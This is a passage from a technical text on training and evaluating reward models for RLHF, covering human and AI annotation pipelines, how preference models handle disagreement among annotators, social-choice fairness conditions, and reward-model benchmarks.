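Language models also tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. This bias matters most when model-written responses are compared with human-written ones, or responses from the annotator's model family with those from another. If both responses come from the same policy, neither has an automatic advantage, though the annotator may still prefer the one closer to its own style.

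A team can look for such biases by having people label a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons and checking how the AI labels differ, for instance in how often they favour the longer response.

### Filtering 40 million comparisons with a small human team

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels to guide AI annotators and catch their mistakes. They collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these included text written by language models, and the quality of the existing labels varied widely.

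AI models first wrote notes on each comparison, covering the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good response would need. The team then repeated the following steps eight times, using fewer than a million comparisons in total:

1. People label some comparisons under a strict protocol. They can use search engines and AI assistants but have to make the final decision themselves. These are the "gold" labels.
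2. AI annotators label other comparisons, with similar gold examples in the prompt. These are the "silver" labels.
3. The team trains a reward model on the silver labels and tests it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold comparison that the reward model gets wrong, the team retrieves up to eight similar comparisons from the unlabelled pool. For each one it gets right with probability $p$, the number is $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A probability of 60% brings in four new comparisons, and 95% brings in one.
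5. The retrieved comparisons go to the AI annotators in the next batch.

A rule that chooses the pairs with the closest scores would skip pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong, because the model gives the two responses very different scores. With this method, a confident mistake leads to as many new comparisons as a narrow one.

The team filtered the remaining tens of millions of comparisons automatically. They trained a second reward model on the gold labels alone. A comparison kept its original label if this model agreed with that label and either the best reward model from the earlier rounds or the AI annotators also agreed. This left 26 million comparisons.

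Many of the other 14 million comparisons had the wrong response marked as better. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. Adding reversed comparisons to the training data raised the average benchmark score of the best 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human annotation, with unpaid help from some of the researchers. Each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. That is roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations, at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $80,000. Nine months is acceptable for a general-purpose dataset, but a team that replaces its policy every few weeks would need a much faster process.

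Liu and colleagues also outline a $50,000 budget for others to follow: 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each, 500,000 guided AI labels at 5 cents each, and several million automatically filtered comparisons at a cent each. The first two items use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the filtered comparisons. Buying 100,000 AI labels instead of 500,000 would leave $20,000, enough to filter two million comparisons.

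### How much the human labels contributed

To see which parts of the process mattered, the team trained reward models on an earlier collection of 16 million comparisons. The table gives the average benchmark score after the first and last of the eight rounds.

| Treatment of the data | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI, with no human guidance | 71.5 | 74.2 |
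| Filtered with human guidance | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels reversed | 77.0 | 83.0 |

In the later, automatic stage, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons brought almost no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 of the filtered comparisons, or 1.8% of the collection, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

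The gain from human annotation depended heavily on the help annotators received. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's score rose by 0.4 points. With the AI-written notes it rose by 1.1 points, and with search engines and AI assistants as well it rose by 3.2. The three tests used different sets of comparisons, and those sets alone had produced reward models up to 0.6 points apart, so the gain from unaided annotators could be chance. The experiment is good evidence for careful checking with tools, but not for replacing AI labels with quick human ones.

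The method works less well for contested preferences. The researchers gave priority to objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Annotators also had to follow a guideline written for each comparison, even if their own taste differed, so the data may leave out minority preferences. In early experiments, mixing comparisons with opposite preferences made reward models rely on superficial features such as formatting. The researchers noticed that benchmark comparisons also tend to have a clear winner, which may partly explain why data of this kind scores so well.

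### Sending probable AI errors to people

Xu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, start from AI labels and ask people to correct the doubtful ones. An AI annotator labels every comparison, and the team trains a reward model on those labels. The team then uses the model to calculate the score gap between the response the AI annotator chose and the one it rejected.

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the data. A negative gap means the reward model ranks the pair in the opposite order from its training label, which often happens when the label is wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most suspicious ones to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with large positive gaps, leaving out many of the doubtful ones, and repeats the process.

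On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The 6% and 7% are shares of the full datasets, but all the human labels were in a randomly chosen quarter of the data, so people labelled about 24% and 28% of that quarter. The reward model then labelled the whole dataset.

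Human labels had little effect when the team simply added them to the AI labels. After five rounds on the Anthropic data, accuracy was 75.7% without human labels and 75.8% with them. It reached 87.7% when the team also counted each human label four times and left out more of the doubtful AI labels. Without those two changes, the wrong AI labels heavily outnumbered the human corrections.

The saving may be smaller with ordinary annotators. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers too rarely for any reward model to predict labels like theirs 90% of the time, so the reference labels in this test must have been much more consistent. Policies trained on the corrected data also beat policies trained entirely on human labels, with win rates of 58.1% against 55.7% on the Anthropic data, but the judge was another language model.

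A more basic weakness is that the method can miss systematic errors. If the AI annotator nearly always prefers longer responses, the reward model learns to do the same. Labels that wrongly favour longer responses then have large positive gaps and look correct, while a correct label favouring a short response looks suspicious and may be reversed. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a small sample of the labels that look safest, less than 0.1% of the data, but this check is meant to catch major misunderstandings. The Skywork method is better protected because it tests each reward model against human labels, which don't depend on the AI annotator. A team using the cheaper method could get some of this protection by having people label a larger random sample.

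### Setting a limit on AI errors

Neither method estimates how many wrong labels will remain. In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a maximum error rate and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. They send each question to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, depending on how uncertain the fast model is. The fast model's internal probabilities were a better guide to this uncertainty than its stated confidence.

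The method sets the two cut-offs using a sample of questions with human answers. For each possible pair of cut-offs, it estimates the error rate $\hat{e}$ and adds a safety margin. If people have answered all $m$ questions in the sample, the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately

$$\hat{e} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{m}}$$

With 3 errors in 100 questions, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, so a team that allows 5% errors would have to send more questions to people. With 15 errors in 500, the observed error rate is still 3%, but the upper limit is 4.3%, which is low enough. In a test on competition mathematics, the method cut labelling costs by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, while keeping errors below 5%.

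Zeng and colleagues treat the human answer as correct, which is reasonable in mathematics. For preferences, a 5% limit would usually be impossible to meet, because even two careful people disagree far more often than that. A team could instead check, for each kind of request, whether the AI annotator agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. An AI annotator that passes this test may still match the same group's preferences every time people disagree.

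## What one score represents when people disagree

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer response A to response B and would get 1 more unit of benefit from it, while the other 40% strongly prefer B and would get 5 more units from it. If everyone chooses the response they prefer, A is chosen in 60% of the labels, and its fitted score is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than B's. But people would benefit more from B on average, by $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$ units.

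These labels don't record how much anyone cares. They would be the same if B were better by 0.1 for the second group, or by 50. The gap of 0.41 reflects only how many people chose A. It can be read as how much better A is only if we assume that people choose less consistently when they care less. If people did that here, each following the Bradley-Terry formula with their own gap, the first group would choose A 73% of the time and the second group 0.7% of the time. A would win only 44% of the labels, and the reward model would favour B.

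An ordinary reward model assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, which is the same for everyone, and that the choices contain no cycles. If most people choose A over B and most choose B over C, then under the model A must beat C by at least the larger of those two majorities.

A group can break this rule even when every member is consistent. Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities. Fang and colleagues point out that scores for $n$ responses provide only $n-1$ free numbers, while there are $n(n-1)/2$ choice probabilities, one for each pair. Ten responses therefore have 9 free numbers and 45 probabilities.

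### When scores fit the choices

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains what a reward model learns when no scores fit the comparisons.

Scores fit the choices exactly if the choices follow Luce's rule, under which the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their weights. This is hard to check in a large dataset, but it is guaranteed if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions. The log-ratio score from the simplified best-of-N analysis then reproduces the choices exactly.

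A team can get such data by sampling good responses from one model and bad ones from another. If the good response is instead written by editing the bad one, the two are no longer independent, so the Bradley-Terry model may not suit the data.

When no scores fit, training still produces some. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with enough data it approaches the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often the team compared it. (They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another.)

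This weighting can determine the ranking. With the three equal camps above, comparing every pair equally often makes all three scores equal, so the model predicts an even split on pairs that divide 67–33. Suppose the team instead compares A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs. The model then gives A a 64% chance against B, which is nearly right. But it ranks C between them, which contradicts the majority on both of the other pairs. If the extra comparisons had been between B and C, the same preferences would have put B first and C last.

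More data doesn't remove the error that comes from fitting scores to choices they can't represent. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for such choices, compared with 2.8 points when scores could represent the choices.

Even when scores can fit the preferences, estimating them from a limited sample can put responses in the wrong order. Two responses are ordered correctly if the error in the estimated gap between their scores is smaller than the true gap, so large gaps, or margins, help. Good connectivity, the measure of coverage introduced with best-of-N data, also helps. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, using labels from an existing reward model.

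| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mostly safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (answers on Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback (general requests) | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two datasets with safety comparisons despite its smaller margins, probably because its questions were more like those in the test. UltraFeedback had a large margin and good connectivity, but it also had the advantage of matching the test data. PKU-SafeRLHF had by far the lowest connectivity but slightly outperformed Anthropic's data, so connectivity is only a rough guide to performance.

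### Close calls and hidden differences

Labels can also split evenly because annotators miss an error. Suppose one of two answers about medication recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, in a fluent paragraph that few annotators check. Nearly everyone would reject that answer if they noticed the danger, but the labels are close to 50–50, so the reward model gives the two answers almost the same score.

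Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a simple formula:

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{true score gap}$$

The true gap is the one an annotator would see after checking everything relevant. The default includes habits such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. With no default, a small gap that everyone sees can produce the same labels as a large gap that hardly anyone notices, and Bradley-Terry fits a small gap in both cases.

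Collecting more labels is an inefficient remedy because the number needed grows with the inverse square of attention. If the true gap is 2 and attention is 0.1, the labels split about 55–45, and identifying the better response with 95% reliability takes at least 81 labels. If attention is 0.01, it takes at least 8,100.

If attention is the same for every comparison and there is no default, all the scores shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order. Uneven attention can reverse the order. In Xing's example, the true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. C's faults are obvious when it is compared with B, but the differences in the other two pairs are hard to see. The log-odds are $\varepsilon$ for A over B, $\varepsilon$ for A over C and $5\varepsilon$ for B over C, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, so the majority favours the better response in every pair.

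If each pair gets the same number of labels, the fitted scores have to predict each response's total wins. When the log-odds are small, the chance of winning is roughly one half plus a quarter of the log-odds. With C's score fixed at 0, matching the wins of A and B therefore requires

$$(s_A - s_B) + s_A = \varepsilon + \varepsilon$$

$$(s_B - s_A) + s_B = -\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon$$

The solution is $s_A = \frac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $s_B = \frac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, so the reward model ranks B above A.

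The same thing happens with more ordinary numbers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and each pair gets 100 labels, A beats both B and C by about 60–40, while B beats C by 88–12. B then has 128 wins in total to A's 120, because its advantage over C is easier to see.

A team can test for this misfit. If scores fit, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons add to zero. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$. Xing applied this test to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where scores fitted perfectly. Sampling noise would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time.

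So no single list of scores fits those votes exactly, but Xing estimates that, after allowing for noise, the best scores lose only about 0.001 bits of information per vote. The evidence for cycles also weakened when ties counted as half a win for each chatbot. Because the votes come from many users and prompts, the test doesn't prove that any majority preferences form a cycle or that inattention is the cause.

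Choices alone can't separate the true gap from attention and habit, whatever model a team fits to them. Giving annotators more time or better tools might make that possible, as Skywork's results with search engines and AI assistants suggest. Response times may also help. In a visual task with known right answers, Xing found that response times gave some information about the size of a difference, while choices showed almost nothing beyond which side was better. But response times didn't help in the *ResponseRank* experiment on preferences.

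### The Borda count

Annotators may also see everything relevant and still want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income. They prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count, a term taken from a voting rule, is its average chance of being preferred to another response.

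The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. The result follows because the fit described earlier ranks responses only by their total wins when every pair gets the same number of labels.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example. Two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. If everyone judges every pair, red wins 7 times, blue 6 times and green twice. Red therefore gets the highest score, even though three of the five people like blue best.

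Red is a reasonable compromise, because nobody puts it last and two people put blue last. But red leads only because green is an option, even though green is nobody's favourite. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Similarly, a reward model's ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the training data.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 wins and green rises to 5, so blue comes first with 6.

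Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the reward model gives this information a low score. This spares most users a small inconvenience but leaves the others without advice they need to pay for college.

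Borda counts give less weight to strong preferences than an average of benefits would. That hurts the low-income students, but it also stops a few people with extreme views from deciding the outcome. The fitted order matches the order of average benefits if the hidden differences act as random noise with the same distribution for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

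### Fairness conditions

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, proposes conditions that a fair method should satisfy. Researchers have tested reward models against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the scores rank the options the same way.

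The fit in the colour example violates majority consistency. Majorities prefer blue to red, blue to green and red to green, but the fit puts red first. Pareto optimality holds if each person's preferences are consistent and every pair has the same number of labels. When everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A wins more comparisons than B and gets a higher score.

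This argument holds only if each response's score can be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of features. Such a model can score one response below another even when everyone prefers the first.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example in which the fitted score reverses a preference even though there is only one annotator. Suppose the features are friendliness and accuracy, the annotator cares five times as much about accuracy, and the model's weights have a fixed overall size. Response A is much friendlier than B and equally accurate. Response C is very slightly less friendly than B and very slightly more accurate, so the annotator prefers C to B. Training can reduce the loss far more by widening A's lead than by ranking B and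 C correctly, so it puts nearly all the weight on friendliness, and B scores higher than C.

Reward models don't usually have a fixed limit on their weights, but disagreement between annotators can still limit how large they get. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction fits some of their labels badly.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. For weighted sums, they could restore it by choosing which responses to compare, assuming, among other things, that response pairs differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts. Majority consistency could still fail. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the training method instead and reports fewer violations of both conditions than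 with Bradley-Terry, but also only for weighted sums.

All of these counterexamples are constructed, so they don't show how often a large reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adapts a voting rule to meet both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum. But no method can meet every condition that people might think fair. Lambert cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few basic fairness criteria.

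### How far from the best average

Another way to judge a method is by how much people benefit from the result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit of the trained policy. They scale each person's benefit from a response from 0 to 1, and assume that each person's choices follow Bradley-Terry with the difference in benefit multiplied by $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, someone who benefits 0.2 more from one response than from the other chooses it 73% of the time.

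If each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. For $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5.

The limit comes from cases where very different benefits produce the same labels. Suppose that 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The other 80% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. With $\beta = 5$, the first group almost always chooses the special response, and the second group chooses it about 38% of the time. Overall, it wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. No method can identify the special response from these labels, even though its average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others.

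RLHF can do worse than this limit. For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice the limit, even when the policy is free to give any response. When a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the worst case grows exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues reach that result with a policy that almost never writes the response that dominates the training comparisons, so the fit is accurate for a response the policy rarely gives. They leave open whether the result would still hold if the comparisons matched what the policy writes.

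How much a minority loses also depends on how strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting policy. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the response's score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

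In the example at the start of this section, A's score was 0.41 higher than B's. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either response, then with a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ it ends up giving A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the labels. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it gives A 98% of the time. With no penalty it always gives A, which researchers call preference collapse.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

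The alternative that needs the fewest changes keeps ordinary labels but has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, where some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained the reward model without indicating which criterion each label used.

They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it agreed with human labels on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

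| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using a pessimistic score, the one that only 1% of the distribution falls below, improved on a single score. A harmful but helpful response has a wide distribution because the two kinds of label disagree about it, so its pessimistic score is low. Using the average of the distribution did no better than a single score.

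This kind of caution suits questions of safety better than questions of taste, because a joke that half of people love and half hate would also get a low pessimistic score. Comparisons alone can't determine the absolute size of the spread, as the section on training explained, so a wide distribution is more useful for flagging a response for human review than for measuring disagreement.

### Separate scores for separate objectives

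If a team knows why the labels conflict, it can train a reward model for each objective and combine the scores. The harmlessness model in the table rarely gave a harmful response the higher score, and the helpfulness model did best on ordinary requests. With a weighted sum of their scores, the team can later change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without buying new labels.

The team needs labels for each objective. That needn't double the cost if the same annotator answers both questions, since annotators spend most of their time reading the responses. But someone still has to choose the weights for the scores, and separate scores don't help when people disagree about what counts as helpful.

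### Separate models for groups or users

If half of users benefit only from response A and the other half only from response B, giving everyone the same response helps at most half of them. A policy with information that distinguishes the two groups can give each group the response that benefits it.

Training a separate model for each group is simple unless the groups overlap. The number of combinations then grows quickly, with ten yes-or-no characteristics making up to 1,024. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid splitting the data by training one policy that takes account of all the groups a user belongs to. Each user gives only one label. As the data grows, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that the best method gives the whole population.

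The number of labels needed rises slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users. Reaching a given accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of users takes ten times as many labels as for a group that makes up half.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the best single choice would have given 8% more benefit than their policy and 28% more than a policy that ignored groups. The theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, so applying it to a chatbot would require generalising across prompts. The method also requires choosing the groups in advance and knowing which ones each user belongs to. Finding hidden groups from the labels is much harder, and one forced choice per person isn't enough to do it (see the section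 on repeated labels).

A team can also train a separate reward model for each user. At a dollar per label, even 100 comparisons would cost $100 per user. To reduce the number of labels needed, some methods model each user's preferences as a mixture of a few shared tastes.

Even an accurate reward model for each user may not be enough to train a policy that satisfies them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, argue that some users' reward models are much harder than others to train a policy on, however well they predict those users' choices. Their method begins with a policy already trained for another user when that gives a better starting point. In tests with 12 simulated users and simulated robots, average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative, and training took 1.1 hours, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary method. The users were programs with simple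 tastes, such as a preferred running speed. Training a large language model separately for each person would cost far more.

### Models without scores

A general preference model takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose, without scoring either. It can therefore represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a cycle has no best response, so the policy must be trained toward a goal other than producing the best one.

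Nash learning from human feedback treats the problem as a game between two policies. Each generates a response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three equal camps, this policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot!* proposes it for language models.

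Nash learning reaches the distortion limit that Gölz and colleagues proved, regardless of which pairs the team compares or how close the policy must stay to its starting point. But it doesn't protect minorities. In the example with colours, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the policy always chooses blue, which two of the five people like least. In the example that opened this section, it always gives A, as would a policy trained on one score without a penalty.

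A general preference model also takes more compute to run than a scalar reward model, because it has to judge responses in pairs rather than score each one once. In a product, users may also dislike a policy that deliberately varies its answers if they expect the same question to get the same advice.

### The case for one score

Using one score per response is simple and needs few labels, because every label helps estimate the same scoring function instead of a separate one for each group or user. The scores also work directly with best-of-N and standard reinforcement learning. With a few thousand labels, a more general model may lose more accuracy from having too little data than it gains from representing cycles. The Arena votes suggest this gain can be very small, at least for averages over many people and prompts.

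A policy also has to give a user one answer to a question, even if it can represent that opinion is divided 60–40. Every rule for choosing that answer favours some people over others. A single score at least makes the choice easy to inspect, because a team can look up which response scored higher and check who would have preferred the other one.

Some disagreement comes from context the reward model lacks, and a team can resolve it by adding that context to the prompt. If the prompt includes the fact that a student comes from a low-income family, the reward model can score information about Pell Grants high for that student and low for others. The same works for someone who has asked for short answers. The team has to collect labels with this context attached, from annotators who share the user's situation or can judge on the user's behalf, but it can still train one reward model with the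 ordinary loss.

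## Checking whether the reward model is good enough

Once a team has decided whose preferences its scores should reflect, it needs to know how well the reward model predicts those preferences and whether a policy trained on the scores will improve. Testing predictions takes much less work than testing a trained policy, so it makes sense to start with the predictions and drop any reward model that fails.

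### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The basic test is to set aside some labelled comparisons before training, then count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Both the prompts and the responses should be new to the model.

No reward model can match every label, because annotators disagree. If they split 75–25 on every comparison, the best possible model always picks the majority's choice and matches a single annotator's label 75% of the time. When the split varies, the highest possible accuracy is the average size of the majority. It is also 75% for a test set in which half the comparisons split 90–10 and half split 60–40.

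A team often knows only how frequently two annotators agree. If that rate is $a$, the ceiling is somewhere between

$$a \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time, so the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy on such labels could be anywhere from 63% to 75%. It is 75% if every comparison has the same split, and 63% if annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model that scored 62% might therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

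Repeated labels on the test comparisons narrow this down, because they show how divided people are. They also show which errors matter. A reward model that disagrees with all five annotators on a comparison has a real fault, while one that agrees with only two of the five may not.

Labeling the same comparison several times helps more in testing than in training, where the network averages out mistakes over many similar comparisons. Suppose people split 75–25 on every comparison, and two reward models pick the majority's choice 90% and 80% of the time. Tested on single labels, they score 70% and 65%, which halves the gap between them. Tested on the majority of five votes, they score 82% and 74%. A team that only wants to rank the two models could instead label more comparisons once each, but it wouldn't learn how close either model is to the ceiling. The team can also reuse the test set for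 every later version, which spreads the cost.

The test responses should come from the policy the team plans to train. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on an existing dataset and another on the policy's own responses. The first was right on 76% of comparisons like those in the dataset, and the second on 63%. But on comparisons of the policy's responses, the first was right on 59% and the second on 66%.

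It also helps to compare the reward model with a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer response. If the rule scores 64% and the model 66%, the model may have learned little beyond a preference for longer responses.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score gaps match how often annotators choose each response. Among comparisons where the model gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose that response about 70% of the time.

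Suppose a team sorts 1,000 test comparisons by the probability that the model gives to its preferred response, and puts 200 in each group:

| Average probability from the model | Annotators chose that response |
|---|---|
| 55% | 53% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 85% | 70% |
| 95% | 81% |

This model is right 65% of the time but 75% confident on average. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, since the standard error for 200 comparisons is over three percentage points, but the pattern in the rows below is clear. In this example, halving every score gap would correct all five rows without changing the order of any responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) rescaled their reward models' scores in a similar way.

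The comparison should use individual votes, because majorities exaggerate how one-sided opinion is and would make correct predictions look too cautious.

Rescaling can't fix every pair if no set of scores fits the choices, a case that Pukdee and colleagues analysed. Errors can also cancel out in the overall table, such as too much confidence about code and too little about poems, so a team should make a separate table for each kind of request.

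A reward model can be well calibrated without being useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every comparison, and it is perfectly calibrated if the order of the two responses is random. Calibration matters most when a team uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which comparisons to send to a person.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks let a team compare its reward model with others before paying for its own test set. RewardBench, the first widely used one, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, covering chat, safety and reasoning. By 2025 the best models scored about 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

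*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, whereas most earlier tests took their prompts from benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate policies. The six parts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions ("answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

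That last part tests whether the reward model gives equally correct answers similar scores, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above a wrong answer. If it scores "red" much higher than "green", a policy trained on its scores will learn to say "red" every time.

Among other tests, PPE measures how well a reward model agrees with real users' votes and how well it picks out correct answers. RMB includes choosing the best of several responses, RM-Bench checks whether a reward model can judge substance regardless of style, and JudgeBench takes pairs from difficult evaluations. The table below shows some of the strongest results from *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, and from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which lists RM-Bench scores for the Skywork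 models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| The same, trained on Skywork's larger dataset | – | 96.0 | – |
| Skill-RM with a 27-billion-parameter model | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM with a 122-billion-parameter model | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

No model in the table leads on everything, and the averages hide large differences within a test. The Skywork model in the first row scored 98.4 on staying on topic in RewardBench 2, but only 66.3 on following exact instructions.

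High scores on one benchmark may not carry over to others. In 2025 Liu and colleagues tested 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests didn't consistently improve. InternLM2, with 20 billion parameters, scored 90.2 on RewardBench and averaged 63.3 on six other tests. A Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2 on RewardBench but averaged 68.6 on the other six. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3 on RewardBench, but on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style points to the wrong answer, it scored 42.1, worse than guessing.

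One likely reason is that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated less closely with RewardBench 2 scores for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. The top models were also similar, since 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

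Newer benchmarks cover narrower uses. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on the preferences of individual users. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that a reward model can score high on the standard tests and still be socially biased. A team should look for the benchmark closest to its own use and investigate if the score is low, though a high score is only weak evidence that the reward model is good enough.

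### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. For each of the 90 pairings, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy lost by using the imperfect version.

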